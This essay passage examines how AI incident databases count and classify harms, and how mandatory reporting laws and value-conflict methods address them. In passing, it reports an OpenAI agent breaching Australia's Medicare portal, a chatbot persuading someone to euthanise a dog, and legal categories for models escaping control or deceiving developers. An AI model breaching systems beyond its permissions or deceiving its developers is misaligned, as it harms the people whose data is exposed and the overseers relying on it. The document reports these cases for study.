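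The yearly totals all show recorded incidents rising. The Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55 percent. It takes these figures from the AIID, so they don't independently confirm the AIID's growth. The AIID held 962 incidents on 10 March 2025. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) quotes a total of 1,366 a year later from the MIT tracker. The database therefore grew by about 400 incidents in that year, and by roughly as many again in the eight months to November 2026. Editors also add older cases, so the number of incidents added in a year differs from the number that occurred in it.

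### Do incidents mirror the guidelines?

Wei and Zhou say the ethical issues they found match the most common principles in AI ethics guidelines. They compared their results with the top three principles in Jobin and colleagues' collection of guidelines: transparency, justice and fairness, and nonmaleficence. Racial and gender discrimination were common, which fits justice and fairness. Physical safety was the third most common issue, just as nonmaleficence was the third most common principle. None of their eight issue types covers transparency, so they could only argue that many incidents happen because even developers can't explain how a model works.

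That argument treats opacity as a cause of failures, whereas many guidelines present transparency as something organisations owe to people. The most common issue in the sample is bad performance, which isn't a principle in the guidelines. Nonmaleficence ties for third place with responsibility, which has no matching issue type.

There is more support for a weaker claim, that the values rank in the same order in the breach counts as in the guidelines. Grouping Wei and Zhou's labels under the nearest value gives 79 for fairness, 36 for nonmaleficence and 12 for privacy, which matches the guidelines' order if transparency is left out. But three items will fall into a given order by chance one time in six, and the order doesn't hold in the generative AI study. There, privacy and security has 47 labels, while the two harms closest to fairness, stereotyping and systems that work worse for some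 groups, have 22 in total.

Even a closer match between the two lists would be hard to interpret, because guideline writers and repository editors read much of the same news, and a few famous scandals could shape both.

### How a coding scheme hides a value

A value will be missing from the results if the coders have no label for it, but it can also be rare or missing when they do have one.

The generative AI study's label for a lack of transparency covers only cases where harm happened because developers failed to explain what a model can and can't do. It applies to three incidents. Another label, "undisclosed or unwelcome use", applies to 80 incidents in which people used AI where others expected human work, for example by passing off generated pictures as an artist's. Some of those people were open about using AI, so not all 80 incidents involve secrecy. Depending on how many do, the data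 contain between 3 and 83 labels for a lack of transparency.

Privacy breaches are similarly spread across categories. The study files sexualised images under psychological harm (46 labels) and impersonation under autonomy (108). If privacy includes people's claim over their own likeness, many of these labels belong with the 47 for privacy and security. If all of them did, the total would be 201, and privacy would move from ninth to first among the study's twelve categories.

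The number of labels allowed per case affects the counts just as much. Suppose a city ombudsman receives ten complaints about software, and a coder records the main value breached in each, then any others.

| Complaint | Main value | Other value |
|---|---|---|
| A supermarket's program gives older staff the worst shifts, and nobody tells them it exists | Fairness | Transparency |
| An insurer's program charges more in immigrant districts, and the insurer won't say why | Fairness | Transparency |
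| An exam program flags dark-skinned pupils as cheats without giving reasons | Fairness | Transparency |
| An interview program openly marks down one regional dialect | Fairness | None |
| A gym secretly sells predictions about its members' health | Privacy | Transparency |
| A landlord's hidden camera identifies tenants' guests | Privacy | Transparency |
| A dating service's chatbot repeats users' messages to strangers | Privacy | None |
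| A care home quietly replaces its night staff with a fall detector, which misses a fall | Nonmaleficence | Transparency |
| A pharmacy robot dispenses ten times the right dose | Nonmaleficence | None |
| A council's program refuses a parking permit without giving reasons | Transparency | None |

If each complaint is counted only under its main value, fairness comes first with four cases, followed by privacy with three, nonmaleficence with two and transparency with one. If the same complaints are counted under every value involved, transparency comes first with seven cases and the other three counts stay the same.

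When each case gets only one label, transparency breaches are undercounted the most, because secrecy so often accompanies something that sounds worse. A coder who must choose between "the insurer overcharged immigrants" and "the insurer didn't explain" will nearly always choose the overcharging. Single labels are still useful to a regulator that wants to send each complaint to one department.

The generative AI study's coders recorded at most two harms per incident. They kept the most severe, judged by the size of the group affected and how bad the harm could be, which leaves out minor but frequent harms. When they couldn't tell whether anyone had come to harm, they assumed someone had. In one case, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, and the coders treated the decision as a mistake, although the dog may have been dying.

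### Changing technology, changing victims

In Wei and Zhou's sample, the most common applications were service robots (a category that includes factory robots and chatbots), language and vision models, and self-driving cars. Of the 18 labels for the cars' problems, 14 concerned physical safety. In the MIT tracker, the most common purpose of a system is now generating deepfake videos. The tracker's language model classified about half of all incidents as intentional, and most of those in the "malicious actors" domain as fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

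The victims seem to have changed too. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* found that most harm fell on people who had not used the system, such as people depicted in deepfakes, and magazine editors who received so many generated stories that they stopped accepting submissions. Malicious use was the most common failure, with 198 labels. False statements by the system were the most common source of harm to users.

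The study contrasts this with earlier work by Velázquez and colleagues on 639 incidents, the vast majority of which harmed the person using the system. The difference may come from the technology, since a driver whose car steers into a parked fire engine is a user but a schoolgirl depicted in a fake nude is not. But Velázquez and colleagues also used language models to classify the incidents, while the Carnegie Mellon researchers read each case themselves. Coding both samples by the same method would show how much of the difference is real, but nobody appears to have done this.

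The Carnegie Mellon researchers conclude that people who choose to use generative AI get its benefits at little risk, while others bear most of the harm. That may be true of malicious use, but as a general claim it depends heavily on which harms get into the news. Journalists will report a deepfake of a celebrity, but usually not a tax penalty that someone incurred by following a chatbot's bad advice.

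Labels also become outdated as technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the methods used before today's language models would now put most incidents under "other". Researchers can revise such a scheme, but then they can't compare new counts with old ones.

### What reaches the news

The AIID relies almost entirely on reports in English. In Wei and Zhou's sample, 89 of the 110 incidents tied to a particular place happened in the United States, China or the United Kingdom. These countries have many AI companies, but the rest of the world probably had more than 21 incidents worth recording in over a decade.

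The interests of individual editors also affect the counts. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. They suspect this is partly because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports. The number of articles attached to an incident is also a bad measure of public interest. One frequent contributor reported stopping the search for articles when new ones added nothing or when time ran out.

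Richards and colleagues also looked at responses to incidents after they became public. In 2023 the AIID began tagging official acknowledgements by the developer or deployer as responses, and by March 2025 it had tagged 163 reports on 48 incidents. On closer reading, only five were official responses that a company had volunteered, such as Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release. The rest were mostly quotes that journalists had obtained or reactions from victims, campaigners and legislators.

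Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9 percent of the database but 29 percent of the incidents with a tagged response. Most of them involved deepfakes. One of the most discussed was the alleged circulation of fake nudes of pupils at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, which has 21 tagged responses although police had not recovered any images. By contrast, crashes of Tesla cars account for 41 incidents, and few cases in which a company ran its own product drew a formal response. There is also tentative evidence that organisations get better answers than individuals do. When a Microsoft product harmed an organisation, Microsoft opened a formal investigation within a month.

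Public reaction therefore depends on more than how serious a breach was or how strong the evidence is. Counts from a database built from news reflect the same preferences.

A larger collection of news reports can still give misleading counts. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* combined 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, with 72 percent coming from the OECD. It did not remove duplicate entries across the repositories, so a famous case can count three times. The study used a language model to extract what organisations and authorities had done in response to each event, based on one article per entry, usually the first one linked. This method found a response in 71 percent of the entries. The true share is probably higher, since the first article about an event may appear before anyone has responded.

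The study added several types of response to an existing list, mainly restrictions on a system, legal and regulatory action, payments and denial. These made up 37 to 42 percent of all response labels in each repository. The researchers warn that lawsuits and fines are public while most engineering repairs are not, so the figures can't show that companies are more likely to end up in court than to fix their software. The language bias also appeared in a check of 375 extracted statements, where 87 percent matched the source and the errors were concentrated in non-English articles.

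### One record, many victims

The AIID counts Robodebt, which sent unlawful debts to about 433,000 Australians, as one incident and the 41 Tesla crashes as 41. Ranking breaches by number of records therefore makes the crashes seem far more important than Robodebt, while ranking them by number of victims does the opposite. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems, along with how to decide when one incident ends and the next begins.

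Counting records tends to understate unfairness compared with physical injury. Car crashes and scams happen one at a time, so each can get its own record. Unfairness often comes from a rule or model applied to thousands of people, and a news story about it produces only one record.

Harm that builds up slowly may produce no record at all. AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event, and the AIID also looks for a single event. The hospital program that underestimated how ill Black patients were did not go wrong on any particular day. It became a case only because researchers obtained the records and published a study. In the generative AI study, harm to the environment has two labels and job loss has one. The study deliberately avoided guessing at long-term effects, which was sensible for coding individual events, so the small numbers are not evidence that those effects are small.

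### What the counts can and cannot support

An incident count is the product of three quantities:

recorded breaches = uses × breaches per use × share of breaches that someone records

Repositories supply only the number of incidents. The rise from 233 to 362 could equally mean that systems became more dangerous, that more people used them, or that journalists and editors looked harder for incidents. All three probably changed between 2024 and 2025.

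Rankings have the same weakness. Suppose a repository contains 40 deepfake scams and 10 biased rejections by hiring software. Suppose also that one scam in 100 gets into the repository, because victims notice that their money is gone, but only one biased rejection in 10,000 does, because applicants seldom learn why they were rejected. The true totals would be 4,000 scams and 100,000 biased rejections, so the repository would rank them in the wrong order. These reporting rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. They are plausibly lowest for unfairness and secrecy, since people who don't know that a system judged them can't report it.

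The counts do support some conclusions. One well-documented record shows that a kind of breach happens in practice, which is useful evidence when a developer says it can't. Several similar records can show how it happens. The wrongful arrests after face matches, for instance, happened in much the same way. The software matched a lookalike, and police arrested that person after a weak check. A count of verified cases also gives a minimum for the true number. And researchers can compare similar incidents within one database, as Richards and colleagues did with responses, as long as they don't assume the proportions hold outside it.

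Rates have to come from sources other than incident repositories, which don't include the cases in which nothing went wrong. The Michigan hospital study was able to show that Epic's model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases because it examined all 38,455 hospital stays, including the uneventful ones. ProPublica could also calculate rates because it had the scores of thousands of defendants who were never rearrested.

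### Would mandatory reporting repair this?

Supporters of mandatory reporting can argue that these faults come from a voluntary system, and that the counts would no longer depend on journalists if companies had to report incidents. They can point to aviation, where shared accident databases get much of the credit for decades of improvement. Developers and deployers also know things that journalists don't, including how many people use a system.

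The present duties wouldn't do much for the counts, because most are narrow, postponed or not yet law.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has postponed the main deadline for one large group of these systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The group includes systems for hiring, credit scoring, welfare and policing, where many of the best-documented breaches of fairness and transparency have occurred. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the reform parliament adopted in June more cosmetic than real and thinks it mainly bought time.

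Authorities began enforcing other parts of the Act, along with new transparency rules, on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Companies must now tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which may help a few more victims realise they have something to report. By late November the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It is uncertain which incidents the reporting rules cover, though. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that they covered an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, but may not cover future incidents.

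California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of incident that count: theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe much more likely. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. An earlier version of the act would have required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. None of these definitions covers a wrongful arrest, a biased hiring tool or a secret credit score.

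OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government about the agent in the Medicare portal, and the government now wants a reporting law. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported in September that laws starting in 2027 might include a duty to report. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. The recommendation on reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), only asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. Its examples are misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, so unfair or secret decisions may again fall outside. Some coverage went further than the recommendation. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026)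 presents the duty as settled, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties".

Wider reporting duties would help more, but a company can report only what it notices. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, had reported 38 percent of incidents. Those were mostly faults that engineers look for. A lender that never compares its refusal rates across ethnic groups has no evidence of discrimination to report, and a duty to report could discourage it from checking. Companies would also decide, at least at first, whether an event met the legal definition.

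Aviation is a less encouraging precedent than it seems, because its databases rely on specialist investigators to establish what happened, and the Tempe crash is one of the few AI incidents investigated that way. A new reporting duty would also make the totals rise sharply in its first year, even if systems had become safer, so nobody could compare them with the old counts.

A reporting law could still produce real rates if it required companies to state how often they used a system as well as how often it failed. Independent auditors would also have to check a random sample of ordinary uses, including those nobody had complained about, to estimate how many breaches the reports had missed.

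## When protecting one value breaches another

An auditor who checks a lender's decisions for ethnic bias needs to know the applicants' ethnicity, but European privacy law restricts who may record it. A lender that doesn't ask applicants for their ethnicity protects their privacy, but makes it hard to tell whether its program treats them fairly.

Two values conflict only when every available option breaches at least one of them. A system can violate several values without such a conflict. SyRI breached both privacy and transparency, but the Dutch state could have respected both by using less data and telling people about it.

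The available options depend on who is choosing. Petersen (2021), in *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, imagines a court that could use a risk program more accurate than its judges. The maker will sell the program only if the formula stays secret, and no open program is as good. The court has to give up either accuracy or transparency, but the maker could provide both by publishing the formula and accepting a smaller profit. When an organisation says that two values conflict, it may only mean that respecting both would cost somebody money.

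Petersen calls the court's problem an internal conflict, because ethical guidelines for AI usually list both values. In an external conflict, one of the values isn't in the guidelines. For example, a bail program might respect privacy and transparency but release people who go on to commit more crimes. A conceptual conflict is between two readings of one value, like the dispute over which kind of equality a fair risk score needs.

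### Testing for bias with sensitive data

The GDPR bans most uses of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not on the list, so a company can test for bias against older women without needing an exception. For data on the list, it can ask people for explicit consent, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

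The EU's AI Act contains an exception for finding and correcting bias, which at first covered only developers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended it to deployers of those systems and to developers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Lawmakers reasoned that deployers can also introduce bias, and that systems outside the high-risk class, such as a tool that scores applications for public permits, can also exclude people. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

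An organisation may use sensitive data under this exception only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and it must record why. It must limit reuse, apply protections such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), control and document access, and keep the data from other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period has ended, whichever comes first. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had asked in January for the exception to stay strictly necessary and clearly limited.

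Two of these conditions could hinder good testing. Keeping the data from "other parties" may rule out some independent audits, although an auditor working on the company's behalf might not count as another party. Deleting the data is a problem if the bias comes back. Amsterdam's reweighting seemed to have fixed Smart Check until the pilot on live applications, and a city that had deleted its test data by then would have had to collect it again.

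The extended exception is also only a permission for deployers and developers of other systems. The amendment states that it creates no obligation to look for bias, so a lender that prefers not to check can still leave the question off its forms.

Technical methods reduce the conflict between protecting privacy and testing for discrimination, but seldom remove it. Synthetic data are invented records that imitate the patterns in real ones. They can show whether a program reacts to a foreign-sounding name, but not how often it wrongly rejects real members of a minority, unless their creators already knew how ethnicity, income and repayment are related. An anonymous table of errors by ethnic group would be enough to calculate error rates, but somebody must first link each person to a group. Guessing ethnicity from surnames and postcodes avoids asking people, but it assigns them an ethnicity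 they never stated, and sometimes the wrong one.

A more promising method is to ask fewer people. Suppose a lender's program wrongly flags 20 percent of the reliable borrowers in an ethnic minority. If a test includes 100 of these borrowers, the measured rate will usually fall within about 8 percentage points of the true one. With 400, it will usually fall within about 4. If such borrowers make up 5 percent of all customers, the lender has to ask roughly 2,000 customers for their ethnicity to find 100 of them, and 8,000 to find 400. Halving the uncertainty requires sensitive data from four times as many people. A lender looking for a large gap therefore needs to intrude on far fewer people than one looking for a small gap.

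The lender would face this conflict even without a program, because human loan officers can be biased too, and checking them for bias requires the same data. The conflict comes from judging people individually. An organisation that uses a program is more responsible for the conflict when it could have avoided judging people. For example, a city that picks welfare files by lottery can check that the lottery is fair without knowing anyone's ethnicity.

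Petersen rejects the general version of this reply, that nobody should use AI where values conflict, because we would then probably never use AI at all. This is a good objection to a blanket rule, but it doesn't answer the more modest demand that an organisation count the conflict as a reason against using AI before it commits itself. Mantelero (2024) supports this kind of timing in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, arguing that an assessment of a system's effects on rights should shape its design and come before its use, rather than serve as a final check.

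### Publishing a model or its data

Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, arrange the values for AI in a circle. Values with a common aim, such as privacy and security, are neighbours, and values in tension, such as privacy and explainability, are opposites. The diagram helps identify possible conflicts, but many demands for transparency can be met without reducing anyone's privacy. Telling a job applicant that a program ranked their application reveals nothing about the other applicants.

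The conflict depends on what the organisation publishes. Training data are the riskiest, because removing names often isn't enough to hide people's identities. A set of health records without names can still identify the only 91-year-old man in a village. A published model can also reveal private information. If a hospital trained it only on patients with HIV, anyone who can work out that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns that the neighbour has HIV.

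Developers can make it harder to infer information about individuals from a trained model by adding random noise during training, a technique called differential privacy. The noise makes the model less accurate, and Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that the loss can be greatest for groups with few records in the training data. A developer who uses the technique to make a model safe to publish may therefore gain transparency and privacy but lose some fairness.

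Explaining one person's result is usually less risky. One exception is the recommendation in the Dun & Bradstreet case that CK be given a list of other people's scores, though the list could leave out their names.

The other danger, which the Dutch state raised in defence of SyRI's secrecy, is that people will game a published model by changing their inputs to get a better result without changing what the model is supposed to measure. A tax office might look for cafés that report very little cash, for example. An owner who learns this can report a little more cash and keep hiding the rest. A motor insurer that gives discounts for years without a crash doesn't have this problem, because the easiest way to get the discount is to drive carefully. Secrecy is therefore easiest to defend when the model relies on signs that are easy to fake.

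Even then, the tax office could publish the kinds of data it uses and keep only the cutoffs secret. It could also inspect some cafés at random, so no owner could be sure that faking the right figures would prevent an inspection.

The objection about earlier choices is stronger here than it was for bias testing. The tax office has to keep its warning signs secret because it chose signs that are easy to fake. If it compared reported sales with suppliers' invoices, it could publish the whole method, because cheating would require help from several other businesses. The privacy problem also often results from an earlier choice. A points system that officials write by hand contains nobody's records, whereas a model trained on past applicants may reveal some of their records. A hospital predicting kidney failure has less choice, since nobody could write an accurate rule without studying patients.

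An organisation that creates a conflict between values still has to resolve it. Someone who promises the same spare room to two friends is at fault, but still has to choose between them. A city that has rejected thousands of people with a badly chosen model owes them an explanation, even if it scraps the model. The earlier choice mainly affects who should bear the harm. If the city could have avoided the conflict, it has a weak case for making the rejected applicants give up their privacy or their chance to appeal.

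### Four ways to weigh breaches

A hospital is considering three devices that warn nurses at night when a confused patient tries to get out of bed. A wristband misses the fewest patients, but most of those it misses have dark skin, and the maker keeps everyone's heart readings. A camera works equally well for all patients and lets nurses and families see what set off an alarm, but it films people in bed. A pressure mat misses the most patients, especially very light ones, and records only when somebody gets up. A committee scores how badly each device would breach each value, from 0 (not at all) to 10.

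| Breach of | Wristband | Camera | Pressure mat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonmaleficence | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Fairness | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Privacy | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Transparency | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 21 | 15 | 18 |

Under a fixed order of values, the committee ranks the values, chooses the device that scores best on the first one, and considers the next value only to break a tie. If nonmaleficence comes first, the hospital buys the wristband. A one-point lead is enough, and the wristband's scores of 8 and 7 on other values don't count. Petersen thinks that ranking values has an advantage in theory, because it can resolve conflicts that would otherwise stay unresolved, but that it does no better in real decisions. One practical problem is that a one-point lead may only be a scoring error.

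The hospital adds up the four scores and buys the camera, which has the lowest total. This assumes that a point of privacy matters as much as a point of any other value. If the committee counts privacy twice, the totals become 28 for the wristband, 24 for the camera and 22 for the mat, so the hospital buys the mat instead. Adding makes sense for someone who believes that all values matter only because of one thing, such as people's well-being, a view Petersen calls value monism. But that person should measure well-being directly, which the committee's scores don't do.

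Under **a minimum for each value**, the hospital rejects any device that breaches any one value too badly. If it allows no score above 6, only the mat is left. This resembles how people usually think about rights, since a hospital can't make up for filming patients in bed by explaining its alarms well. The result depends heavily on the limit, since a limit of 4 rules out all three devices and a limit of 9 rules out none, which leaves the choice open. Rejecting the camera to protect patients' privacy could also leave another patient with a broken hip, if the mat gives no alarm when the camera would have.

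So the same scores lead to three different purchases. The committee could make the scores more precise and still disagree, because the disagreement comes from the rules for combining them.

In case-by-case judgment, the committee discusses the whole situation and gives its reasons. It might notice that the wards don't all need the same device, and offer cameras to patients who agree and mats to the rest. It would then have to ask who can agree on behalf of a confused patient. With a formula, the committee would not have considered either point. But another committee might decide differently on the same facts, and a committee under pressure to save money can find plausible reasons to choose the cheapest device.

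Petersen similarly argues that some conflicts have no resolution and that decision-makers should accept this. Yurrita and colleagues want people with different interests in a system to negotiate such tensions instead of leaving them to its engineers. In *Navigating the Nexus of ethical standards and moral values*, Hammerschmidt (2025) recommends combining fixed standards with judgment that considers context. For the hospital, that could mean setting a limit that excludes only the worst breaches, and talking to patients' families about the devices that pass.

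### The Commission's four levels

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method for assessing how AI affects people's rights. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, wrote it as advice for researchers who want EU funding and for the people who review their projects. The European Commission's research department issued it in May 2026, but the document states that it "does not constitute official EU guidance".

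*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method in which researchers rate the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. They consider how likely harm is and how many people it could reach, and then how serious it would be and how hard to put right. They don't convert the levels to numbers or average across rights. One reason to rate each right separately is that, according to Mantelero, organisations pay little attention to other rights in the data protection assessments they already carry out.

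Mantelero also led work on a similar model for Catalonia. In an interview with APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, he said the model has four levels because people would tend to put everything in the middle if there were three or five. The levels are descriptive rather than mathematical, which he called typical of work on fundamental rights.

Suppose the hospital's committee counts 0 to 2 as low, 3 to 5 as medium, 6 to 8 as high and 9 or 10 as very high. The camera then rates very high for privacy and low for everything else, while the mat rates medium throughout. These ratings don't determine which device to choose, but they show that if the hospital prefers the camera, it should address privacy first, for instance by asking for one that shows only outlines and stores nothing.

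Averaging such levels would be a mistake even if all rights could be measured in the same unit. The levels are ordered, but nobody has said how far apart they are. Suppose one system is very high for privacy and low for fairness, and another is high for both. With the four levels numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first system has the lower, and so better, average, 2.5 against 3. Numbered 1, 2, 4 and 8, the second system does, 4 against 4.5. Both sets of numbers respect the order, so the levels alone aren't enough to determine which system is better.

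Other assessors do use numbers. Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, score each right affected by LoanLens, a loan system. In the scores published by MediaLaws (2025), the possible effect on human dignity gets 10 for intensity and 2 for the effort needed to put it right, which average to a severity of 6. The effects on the right to property and the freedom to conduct a business also have a severity of 6. Numbers are easier to track when a system changes, and readers can see how the assessors reached them. But the equal scores may lead readers to conclude that LoanLens threatens dignity exactly as much as it threatens business freedom, which the calculation doesn't support.

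From 2 December 2027, certain deployers of high-risk AI systems must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The draft template, which is separate from Mantelero's advice, is open for comment until 15 January 2027. Practice is needed, because FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, found in interviews that many people who work with high-risk AI don't know how to assess these risks systematically.

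### Comparing without a common unit

The main argument against averaging is that the values are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures them all. Adding a privacy score to a safety score would then be like adding litres to degrees, and the sum wouldn't measure anything.

The philosopher Joseph Raz described a test for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose the committee finds neither the camera nor the mat better, and still finds neither better after the maker improves the mat so that it catches one more patient a year. Then the two were never equal, because if they had been, any small improvement would have made the mat the better choice. No single scale can represent the committee's view, since on a scale one option always has more than the other or the same amount. A critic can reply that the committee is merely unsure, and that a better-informed one would find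 the right numbers. The test can't rule this out, because an unsure committee would respond in much the same way.

The stronger objection is that the hospital has to buy something, and choosing one device over another compares them even if nobody writes down a number. The mat is 5 points better than the camera on privacy and a total of 8 points worse on the other three values. If the hospital buys the mat, and the other three values count equally, it has implicitly given a point of privacy more than 1.6 times the weight of a point on any other value. On this view, refusing to average the scores only hides the weights, which makes them harder to criticise.

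This argument is right that the values must be compared, but they can be compared without a common unit. Most people would agree that a broken hip is worse than a nurse seeing someone in pyjamas, without knowing how many times worse. The figure of 1.6 also describes only one purchase. If the hospital bought the mat because it refuses to film patients in bed, it set no exchange rate between privacy and safety, and the figure won't help predict what it buys next.

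The objection does show that rating each right on four levels can't settle the decision by itself. Someone still has to say why a very high risk to privacy is or isn't worse than a medium risk to every right, and patients can challenge that judgment only if the hospital writes it down. Separate ratings make this easier than a total does, because they keep a record of the risks that were outweighed. If the hospital chooses the mat and a patient falls without an alarm, its records will show that it knew the mat would miss more people and accepted that risk to protect privacy. The patient's family can then ask whether that was reasonable and what the hospital owes them.
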